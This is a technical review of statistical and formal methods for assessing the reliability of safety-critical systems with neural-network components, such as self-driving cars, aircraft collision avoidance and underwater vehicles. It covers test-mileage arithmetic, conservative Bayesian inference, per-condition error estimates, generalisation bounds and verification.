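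Researchers have changed their view of how much the independence of failures matters. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) reported a belief that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but called for more study. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites later work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect.

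### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates. Both were about conventional software, but their arguments do not depend on how developers produced it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, were engineers at NASA. Their premise is that a program's failures are random over time because its inputs are. They then take a typical requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure of one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. (This is the average wait for a first failure. The 95 per cent bound requires three times as long.)

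They next ask whether testers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.0008 after six were removed. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. The calculation favors the method by assuming that a trend fitted to six points holds for seventeen more bugs.

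Another option is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, the vote fails about three times in 10¹² executions. But the testers would have to show that the failures are independent. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If not, they might fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure in either case. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

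Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. Their proof covers only methods that depend on observed failures. They admit that someone may find a formula that avoids the problem, but they think this is unlikely.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion but use Bayesian statistics, which treat probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. They ask what an assessor with no other information should expect of a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure. One way to represent such ignorance is to give every possible failure rate λ equal weight before the test. Each rate then keeps weight in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the probability that it would have produced the clean record. Averaging the chance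 of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

probability of surviving t more hours = t₀/(t₀ + t).

The probability is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours, an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the next million. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of another billion. The same weights give a 5 per cent probability that the failure rate exceeds 3/t₀, so the Bayesian limit here equals the classical one.

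A critic could object that nobody is this ignorant about a carefully developed system, and that giving equal weight to every failure rate favours very high ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can dispute the details of how to represent ignorance, but argue that changing them won't close a gap of several orders of magnitude. An assessor who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it can be expected to run for a million hours before failing must essentially have believed that before the test.

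One possible justification for such a belief is the development method's record. If the method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even after ten successes there is a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Mathematical proofs are another possible justification, but they cover a description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Combining such evidence with testing supports a stronger claim than either does alone, but in their view the gain is not dramatic.

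They do not regard the 10⁻⁹ requirement as absurd. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years of service. Those figures imply some 100 million flight hours, a thirtieth of what the 95 per cent bound demands, so even a perfect record over the fleet's whole life would not establish the claim by this test.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but objected to two uses of it. Some readers had taken it to set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect. Others had used it to defend certifying systems without any probabilistic justification. They replied that the people making decisions about a system should know if the evidence leaves little confidence in it.

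### RAND's mileage calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

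At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the benchmark is about 270 times less demanding than the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for aircraft.

Claims that allow for some deaths require far more driving. If the car is as safe as a human driver, estimating its fatality rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, in which about 96 people would die. If the car is 20 per cent safer than a human driver, the fleet must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference.

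Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, so the distance is now achievable. But a company usually collects such mileage after it has begun carrying passengers, and over several versions of its software. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in a message to a mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), called the RAND paper dated because every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience, and because the human rate used for comparison varies so much with conditions that a company can choose one that makes its cars look safer.

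### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone is not enough, an assessor has to bring in other evidence without assuming too much. Ordinary Bayesian inference makes this difficult because it requires a complete prior, a curve that gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify a whole curve, and when the test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts they made up.

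Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe a method that avoids this because it requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the claim the least support.

In the paper's main example, the claim is that a self-driving car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car's rate is at most a hundredth of that, or 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines fail too.

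For a record without fatalities, the worst prior puts all its probability on two fatality rates. It places the 90 per cent on the target itself, the highest rate consistent with the assessor's belief. It places the remaining 10 per cent just above the human rate, where the claim is barely false. A car only slightly more dangerous than a human driver is the hardest to rule out, because a much more dangerous one would probably have killed someone during the test.

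After n miles without a fatality, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

0.9 e^(−εn) / (0.9 e^(−εn) + 0.1 e^(−pn)),

where ε is the target and p the human rate. This reaches 95 per cent at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

Fewer miles are needed mainly because the calculation starts with 90 per cent confidence that the car meets the target rate. A car at the human rate has a 47 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the target rate has a 99 per cent chance. A clean record is therefore only about 2.1 times as likely for the safer car, which is just enough to raise the odds that the car meets the target from 9 to 1 (90 per cent) to 19 to 1 (95 per cent).

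An assessor with only 10 per cent prior confidence that the car meets its target needs 476 million miles of clean driving. The formula gives RAND's 275 million miles at a prior confidence of about 49 per cent, so the method saves no miles for an assessor who thinks the car has more likely than not missed its target. No amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it.

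The method's result is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems without learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and from the record of similar systems. For a neural network, Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose deriving the prior from the checks made during data collection, training and verification, but they list several steps of their argument as open problems. At present, a figure of 90 per cent for a learned detector would be based mostly on judgement.

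A fatality greatly changes the calculation. To claim a rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one death, an assessor who gives every rate equal weight needs 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method, with 90 per cent prior confidence, needs 3.9 billion. The worst prior now places that 90 per cent at the bottom of its range, 10⁻¹⁵, instead of the top, because a death counts most strongly against the lowest rate. The required mileage therefore depends on this floor, which had no practical effect before the death. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles, and few assessors could say which of the two floors is right.

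A prior that is conservative for one claim may be too favourable for another. Salako and Muhammad calculated the worst-case probability that software will survive its next m demands. When there have been no failures, the worst prior places part of the doubt on a failure rate low enough for the software to have passed the tests but high enough to cause failures soon, rather than just above a stated limit. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who reuse the worst prior from a different claim will be too optimistic.

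Poor records can have the same effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. As long as the monitor makes no errors, it does not matter whether the log distinguishes the two. After a single error, an assessor whose log says only "failure" can regain the lost confidence with enough further clean operation. An assessor who knows that the error was a false alarm may never regain it if they have set a floor only for the two error probabilities combined. The worst prior can then describe a good monitor that misses dangers but never raises false alarms, and the observed false alarm rules that monitor out. The coarse log hides this doubt, even though it seems a cautious basis for the calculation. Setting a separate floor for each kind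 of error makes recovery possible again.

### Fleets, simulation, rare scenarios and near misses

Several methods are meant to produce more evidence in less time. The simplest is to test many copies at once. A thousand identical cars driving for an hour provide as much evidence as one car driving for a thousand hours, if they drive in a representative mix of conditions. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, would accumulate 3 billion hours in a little over eight years, but a test that large would amount to ordinary use on public roads.

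*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting this risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as evidence of safe operation builds up. The even-odds result shows that such a fleet could grow only slowly on test evidence alone. If a company plans to drive as far next year as it has in its entire accident-free history, an assessor with no other information should give it a 50 per cent chance of staying accident-free. The first cars on the road have no such history, so the case for their safety needs other evidence.

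Simulation accumulates miles much faster than road driving. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times RAND's figure. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulator and the program that checks the results can be trusted. For a camera-based system, the simulator has to reproduce whatever makes the network fail, such as glare on a wet road. If it renders the glare wrongly, simulating more miles will repeat the error without revealing it.

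A third approach, called importance sampling, concentrates the testing on rare, dangerous scenarios and then corrects for how often they occur. Suppose the shuttle's operator wants to claim fewer than one collision per million encounters, and low sun occurs in 1 per cent of them. If collisions happen only in low sun, the operator needs to show fewer than one collision per 10,000 low-sun encounters, which takes 30,000 collision-free low-sun encounters instead of 3 million ordinary ones. This smaller number of tests is enough only if the other 99 per cent of encounters are safe. To show by testing that they also have fewer than one collision per million, the operator needs about 3 million of those as well. The 1 per cent figure must also be accurate, because if low sun occurs in 3 per cent of encounters, the risk is three times as high.

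How much faster than real time a test can run depends on how often the system receives input in operation. In an example by Butler and Finelli, each test takes a tenth of a second and the requirement is again a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. If the system receives one input a day, the expected test time is 1.3 years. For a flight control system, which receives at least ten inputs a second, it is still 1.14 million years. Accelerated testing is therefore more promising for an emergency shutdown system than for a steering system, provided that testers can judge results as quickly as they produce them.

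Finally, testers can count events that are more frequent than deaths. In the RAND calculation, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash are enough to support a claim that a car matches the human crash rate, and 3.9 million without a reported injury are enough for the injury rate. To draw conclusions about deaths, testers also need to know how many crashes the car has for each death. For human drivers in 2013, the ratio was about 174 to 1. A self-driving car might avoid nearly all small bumps in car parks but occasionally fail to see a lorry at full speed, and it would then have far fewer crashes for each death.

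Near misses have the same weakness, and someone must also decide what counts as a near miss. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims based on a falling number of disengagements (when a test driver takes over), although they consider forecasts from this trend useful for planning. Disengagements are mostly failures that somebody caught, so their number is weak evidence about the uncaught failures that will cause most of the deaths.

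### When an earlier version's record may count

Developers often retrain a network, and each new version has no record of its own. The RAND fleet of 100 cars covers 420,000 miles a week. A company that updates its software every week would need about 65,000 cars, driving without a break, to collect 275 million miles on one version.

Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful, and counting it in full assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a numerical degree of confidence in that assumption. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor holds the same prior belief about it as before. The assessor also has a stated degree of confidence that version B is no worse than A. The claim again requires 95 per cent confidence that B matches a human driver.

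| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One per cent of doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80 per cent, B needs more miles than A did, even when the assessor uses A's record. This is because the assessor had a direct belief about A, 90 per cent confidence that it met its target, but knows B only through its comparison with A. If the same development evidence supports the same belief about B, the assessor should state that belief and use it.

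Beyond a certain point, driving more miles without a death in A increases the number of such miles that B needs. The worst prior includes a small chance that A was nearly perfect and B is slightly worse than a human driver. That chance grows as A goes longer without a death, because it becomes more plausible that A was nearly perfect.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a change of season, with the vehicle unchanged. The vehicle has driven in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer, when 9 per cent of scenarios are adverse instead of 14 per cent. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim is that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000.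 After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, but they replace only about 120 summer ones. Extra winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

They leave cases where both the software and its surroundings change to future work. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini had already applied this kind of reasoning to a vehicle that its developers had improved.

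The hard part is justifying confidence that the new version is no worse. For a change of season, weather records provide some support. For a repaired program, Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that small improvements build trust only when engineers understand how the changed part affects the rest. A retrained network hardly meets that condition, because nearly all its weights have changed. A higher average score on the old test images is weak evidence, because it can hide worse performance on rare cases.

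Replaying recorded drives through the new network is better, since it shows whether the network misses anyone the old one detected. But the recordings contain only what the cameras recorded while the old version was driving. If the new version brakes later or takes a different line through a junction, testers have to simulate the rest of the encounter.

The earlier record is easiest to reuse when an unchanged part of the system, such as a simple radar-based emergency brake, limits the risk. Even then, the retrained network may make mistakes that the old one didn't, and the brake's record covers only mistakes the old network made.

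## Estimating reliability from operating conditions, test data and robustness

A failure rate applies to one operational profile, so a company that moves its shuttle to a sunnier city would need to run another long test. Alternatively, engineers can measure the perception component's error rate in each condition and weight each rate by how often the condition occurs. For a new city, they only need to change the weights.

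Suppose a detector's error rate depends only on whether an image shows ordinary daylight, rain or glare:

| Condition | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rain | 9% | 10⁻³ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Glare | 1% | 5 × 10⁻² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All | 100% | | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

Glare affects 1 per cent of images but causes nearly three quarters of the errors. On a route where glare makes up 5 per cent of images and ordinary daylight 86 per cent, the same network's total error rate is 2.7 × 10⁻³, nearly four times the original rate.

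Testers can use the same arithmetic to decide which images to collect. A random sample of 10,000 images will contain about 100 with glare, and the detector will get about five of them wrong. Five errors in 100 are compatible with a glare error rate from 1.6 to 11 per cent, so glare might contribute between 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻³ to the total error rate. Adding 5,000 more glare images narrows this range to between about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. But the testers must still weight the error rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in operation, because a plain average over the enlarged set would give an error rate of 1.7 per cent, which is 25 times too high.

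Estimating the weights takes less work than estimating the error rates. It requires recordings of ordinary driving, but the pedestrians in them don't have to be labelled with bounding boxes.

### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply this kind of weighting to a real detector. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night, and keep a tally of detections and misses for each. The estimated detection rate in a situation is

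(detections + 1) / (detections + misses + 2).

The added numbers represent a weak prior belief that success and failure are equally likely, and they keep small samples from giving extreme results. For example, the detector missed the only truck on a foggy night in the test data. The raw detection rate is zero, but the estimate is one third. Each estimate also has an uncertainty score, 2/(n + 2) for n observations, which is 0.67 for the single truck and approaches zero as n grows.

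The researchers trained the YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and tested it on 10,000 images from a separate part of the collection. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
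| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. With only 22 people in that group, the true detection rate could be from about 10 to 44 per cent, which is far too wide a range for a safety claim. But even 44 per cent is well below the rate in clear daylight, so the detector is very probably worse in fog at dawn or dusk, unless most of the 22 people appeared in the same few images. The choice of prior also matters more for this group. Changing it from very pessimistic to very optimistic moves the fog estimate from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent, but the clear-day estimate by only 0.04 percentage points.

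None of these figures measures how often a car would hit someone. The tally counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly in front of the car, though Herd and colleagues acknowledge that missing the nearer person is more critical.

When they combine the estimates for each situation, weighted by frequency, they get the same 65.3 per cent as from the pooled data, but with an uncertainty score 21 times higher. They take this as a sign that the pooled estimate can be overconfident. However, at least part of the increase comes from the method, because each situation has its own prior. Dividing the same data more finely therefore raises the combined score, even if the detector performs equally well in every situation. If the test images match the operational profile, the pooled figure is a good estimate of the overall rate. The separate estimates are more useful, since an engineer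 can use them to exclude fog at dusk from the operational design domain or to collect more data there.

Herd and colleagues intend the tallies to grow during operation, for instance while a detector runs in a car without controlling it. If the car assigns a probability of 80 per cent to a dry road and 20 per cent to rain, a miss adds 0.8 to the dry tally and 0.2 to the wet one. Updating the tallies this way requires a means of finding out which people the detector missed, as well as good information about the weather. When the researchers deliberately moved even a small number of clear-day results into the fog tally, the fog estimate rose visibly. Such labelling errors are dangerous because they make the detector's performance in the worst situations look better than it is.

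The number of situations also grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four possible values each would give about a million situations, and the whole test contained only 24,650 people. The method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, although misses may cluster around, for example, people in dark clothing at night. It also cannot account for conditions left off the list.

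### Dividing the inputs into small cells

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the inputs much more finely, into cells so small that all the inputs in one are nearly identical, and measure how often the network errs within each cell. This brings robustness into the calculation, because a network that is right about one image may be wrong about another that looks the same to a person.

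They estimate the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input, λ, as a weighted sum over all m cells:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the proportion of that cell's inputs that the network gets wrong. The formula is the same as for day, rain and glare.

They demonstrate the method on a task set by Siemens Mobility, a rail and transport business. The inputs are points in the unit square, each with one of two labels, which might stand for red and green traffic lights. The network has to predict each point's label from its position.

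The first step is to choose the cell size. All points in a cell should have the same correct label, so the cells must be smaller than the distance between differently labelled points. The researchers estimated this distance from the data as 0.004013 and made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250).

Next, they use kernel density estimation to estimate how often each cell occurs. They place a smooth hump over every recorded point and add up the humps to form a surface. To get each cell's probability, they multiply the surface's height at the cell's centre by the cell's area. They repeat the estimate on random resamples of the data to see how much it varies.

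To estimate the error rate in a cell, they draw random points from it, run the network on them and count the wrong answers. If the recorded points in the cell all have the same label, they use that label as the correct answer. If the recorded points have different labels, they assume that the network is wrong everywhere in the cell. If the cell has no recorded points, they use the network's own majority answer as the correct one.

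The method uses the correct label, whereas ordinary robustness tests check only whether the answer stays the same. A network that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust, as Dong and colleagues point out, but useless.

Finally, they add up the products and their variances. If the estimates are independent of each other, the variance V of one cell's contribution is

E(λᵢ)² V(Opᵢ) + E(Opᵢ)² V(λᵢ) + V(λᵢ) V(Opᵢ),

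where E is the mean. The upper limit for λ with 97.5 per cent confidence is the estimated total plus 1.96 standard deviations. For the Siemens task, the published estimate is 0.4891 per cent and the upper limit 0.4899 per cent. These two figures do not fit the published variance of 0.000004, which would put the limit at about 0.88 per cent. They do fit if 0.000004 is really the standard deviation, which seems the likelier explanation.

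The researchers also tried the method on two other sets of points:

| Data | Error on test data | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens task | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens task, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because inputs are most frequent near the boundary between the two labels, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

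The large differences from the test error are harder to explain. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of λ, yet for the sparse points it is nearly ten times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness. The treatment of empty cells is another likely cause. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote treats its wrong answer as correct, and the cell counts as free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the gap being widest for the sparse points and narrowest for the dense ones. The researchers concede that the vote fails where the network does worse than chance. This error lowers the estimate of λ and so makes the system look safer than it is.

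### Images, an underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Even splitting the range of each number in half would produce 2^196,608 cells, a number with about 59,000 digits, so nobody can examine them all.

Dong and colleagues therefore first train a variational autoencoder to compress the images. This neural network reduces each image to a few numbers (8 or 16 in their experiments) and reconstructs an approximate image from them. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed form. They then define a cell around each reconstructed image, containing all images that differ from it by at most a small amount in any pixel. Finally, they measure the error rate in a limited number of randomly selected cells and average the rates, weighted by the operational profile.

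Errors within a cell can be very rare, and finding a one-in-a-million error by random sampling takes millions of samples. The researchers instead use multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more likely stages. A one-in-a-million event might be divided into six stages, each with a one-in-ten probability given the one before. They estimate each stage's probability from a modest number of samples and multiply the results. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, this took 6.7 seconds per cell.

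The shortcut places cells only around images already recorded, so a scene unlike any of them has no weight in the average.

The researchers applied the method to an underwater vehicle that had to inspect objects in a simulated wave tank. There were six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's own docking cage. A hazard analysis showed that if the vehicle misclassified an object, it could come too close and hit the object. The researchers also used a real four-wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Both vehicles used the YOLOv3 detector, in one version with ordinary training and another with adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers alter images to mislead the network and then train it on them.

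The table shows average precision on test images. This score combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Vehicle and object | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, all six objects | 91.7% | 85.4% |
| Underwater, docking cage | 91.1% | 71.5% |
| Ground, all five signs | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| Ground, one-way sign | 99.0% | 52.0% |

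For the underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification even though precision fell. For the ground vehicle, precision fell so much that the training appeared to make the detector less reliable. An engineer might therefore have chosen the wrong version for the ground vehicle by looking only at robustness, or for the underwater vehicle by looking only at precision.

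The estimates cover only whether the network classifies the object correctly, not whether it locates the object correctly or detects it in time, both of which the emergency brake needs. To keep the underwater study simple, the researchers also removed images with more than one labelled object.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independence between cell estimates is hard to justify in practice, and that recorded data often do not follow the operational profile. For images, they also ignore the errors in the individual cell estimates because they attribute most of the uncertainty to the random choice of cells.

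For a camera on a vehicle, the most serious assumption is probably that all images within a cell are equally likely, which amounts to adding random noise to each pixel. Low sun changes thousands of pixels together, by much more than the width of a cell. The method therefore measures how often noise causes the network to make errors, and accounts for low sun only if the recorded images include it. The researchers acknowledge that real variations, such as changes in lighting, may follow a different distribution.

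They doubt that any other method reaches the same rigour with weaker assumptions. They may well have been right, but the assumptions could still be wrong. They also suggest that their estimates could serve as the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference, in which case an estimate that is too low would make the final claim too strong.

### Complete and representative data

All these estimates need test data that resemble real operation. EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), partly to find out how developers could check this. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. The project partners were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells software for verifying neural networks. They worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding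 damage on aircraft, and helping drones avoid collisions.

A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain, and representative if those conditions occur in the same proportions as in use. The two aims conflict because a representative set of 10,000 images has only 100 with glare, which may be too few for the network to learn from, and adding more makes the set less representative. Galibert and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable and want developers to document how they made it. For testing, developers can largely correct the proportions with weights, as in the glare example, but weights cannot make up for a missing condition.

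The project identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and tested published methods and commercial tools. None could isolate even some of these factors, and all required an expert to interpret the results. They gave some useful information about tables and images, but not about speech. The methods fall short because measuring completeness objectively requires knowing everything there is to observe. Galibert and colleagues recommend using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and then using the trained network's errors to find what is still missing.

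Test data can also resemble the training data too closely. Developers often take images from video, where neighbouring frames are almost identical. If they randomly assign frames to training and testing, nearly every test image has a near-copy in the training set, and the network scores far better than it would on a new road. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, by Brat at NASA, describes software that cuts the video into blocks, assigns each block to either training or testing, and discards the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

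### What generalisation bounds promise

A network may fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that, with a stated confidence, the network's error rate on new inputs exceeds its error rate on the available data by no more than a calculated amount.

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight control, examined such guarantees in a ten-month project that ended in March 2020. Their example was a neural network that guides an aircraft to a runway. EASA called the project's report a first major step towards defining learning assurance, but noted that the work relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on a second joint project, explains that the guarantees in the first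 project were to form part of the safety assessment, together with runtime monitoring and filtering of the network's outputs.

The simplest bound applies to a finished network and n independent test images that played no part in its development. With confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, this is 1.2 percentage points.

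If the developers test M networks on the same images and keep the best, the winner may owe part of its score to luck. The bound then becomes

√( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

which is 1.9 points for a hundred networks. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any such comparison to avoid invalidating the guarantee. They also correct the wording of the 2020 report, which could give the impression that test images have a role in the training cycle.

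If developers derive the guarantee from the training images instead of a separate test set, M must count every network that different weights could produce, because training chooses among them. A detector with ten million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 320 million possible versions, so ln M is about 222 million. With a million training images, the formula limits the increase in the error rate to 1,050 percentage points. This limit is correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Developers would need about a trillion images to reduce it to one point.

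For a small controller with 1,000 8-bit weights and ten million training examples, the same formula gives 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be informative.

The bound is so loose for large networks because it has to hold for every network that training could produce, including those that have memorised the images. Training usually finds much better networks, and more refined bounds try to account for this, for example by using the size of the weights instead of their number. Galibert and colleagues tested several bounds and found, as in the calculation above, that they could be precise for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They also note that some measures based on the size of the weights are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network that scores better on such a measure may do worse on new data.

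Even a tight bound limits only the average error, and a network with a low average error can still fail every time in a particular situation. Galibert and colleagues set a target of 95 per cent accuracy for detecting aircraft damage, and stress that developers must also find out how the errors in the remaining 5 per cent of cases are distributed.

The bounds also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Cima and colleagues call checking this assumption an essential prerequisite, which is one reason to add a runtime monitor. In the glare example, a bound calculated for the first route does not apply to the second, where the error rate is four times as high. Brat considers the assumption reasonable for predicting an aircraft's climb from large amounts of flight data, but not for recognising runways or debris on them. NASA researchers instead built a series of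 test sets that differed more and more from the training data and observed how quickly performance fell. This shows roughly how much change a network can tolerate, but does not provide a mathematical guarantee.

### What formal verification proves

Formal verification programs try to prove that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given region, not just for a tested sample.

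Some programs do this by calculating with ranges. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass on the value of x, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, which is always zero. A program that records only that both neurons' values lie between 0 and 1 will calculate an output range of −1 to 1. If the requirement is that the output stay below 0.5, the program cannot prove that the network meets it, even though it does.

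The program can improve the result by dividing the input range. If it examines 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5 and so on, the calculated output never exceeds 0.25 and the proof succeeds, but it takes four calculations instead of one. With five inputs, dividing each range into four takes 1,024 calculations. For an image with 196,608 inputs, it would take 4 to the power of 196,608. Practical tools use more sophisticated shapes than ranges and divide only where they need to, but they still trade precision against scale.

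Other programs, called solvers, translate the network into logical and arithmetic constraints and search for an input that violates the requirement. If a solver covers all cases and finds no such input, the requirement holds. In many networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the computation required can still grow very quickly with network size.

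Collision avoidance suits these methods well. ACAS Xu, the drone system in the MLEAP project, is based on large tables that list the right manoeuvre for each situation, and researchers have trained small networks to replace the tables. In the most studied version, each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. An engineer can write a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, do not order a turn" as limits on these five numbers, and a proof covers every encounter within those limits. The tables also provide a reference for what the network should do.

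Such a proof assumes the inputs are correct, so it does not cover a sensor that gives the wrong distance. A single correct output does not guarantee a safe flight either. To show that a flight is safe, engineers have to use reachability analysis, which combines the network with a model of how the aircraft move and calculates which positions they can reach after each command.

Pedestrian detection has no such definition in pixel values, so engineers prove something much narrower for camera images, for example that changing any of the pixels in one particular image by up to 1 per cent will not alter the network's answer. Galibert and colleagues found that most stability and robustness properties that can currently be verified are local ones like this, except where the network has few inputs.

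Brat describes Prophecy, a tool that starts from the network instead of the requirement. It infers a region of inputs in which the network probably gives a particular answer, then tries to prove that the network always gives that answer there. If the inputs are camera images, an engineer would still have to find out which real scenes produce images inside the region.

Such proofs would be useful in a reliability estimate. Dong and colleagues suggest conservatively giving credit only for the part of a cell that the proof covers. With five inputs, a proof for a region 90 per cent as wide as the cell covers 59 per cent of its volume (0.9⁵). With 196,608 inputs, even a region 99.9 per cent as wide covers only about 10⁻⁸⁵ of the volume. If all the images in the cell are equally likely, the network would get virtually no credit for the proof.

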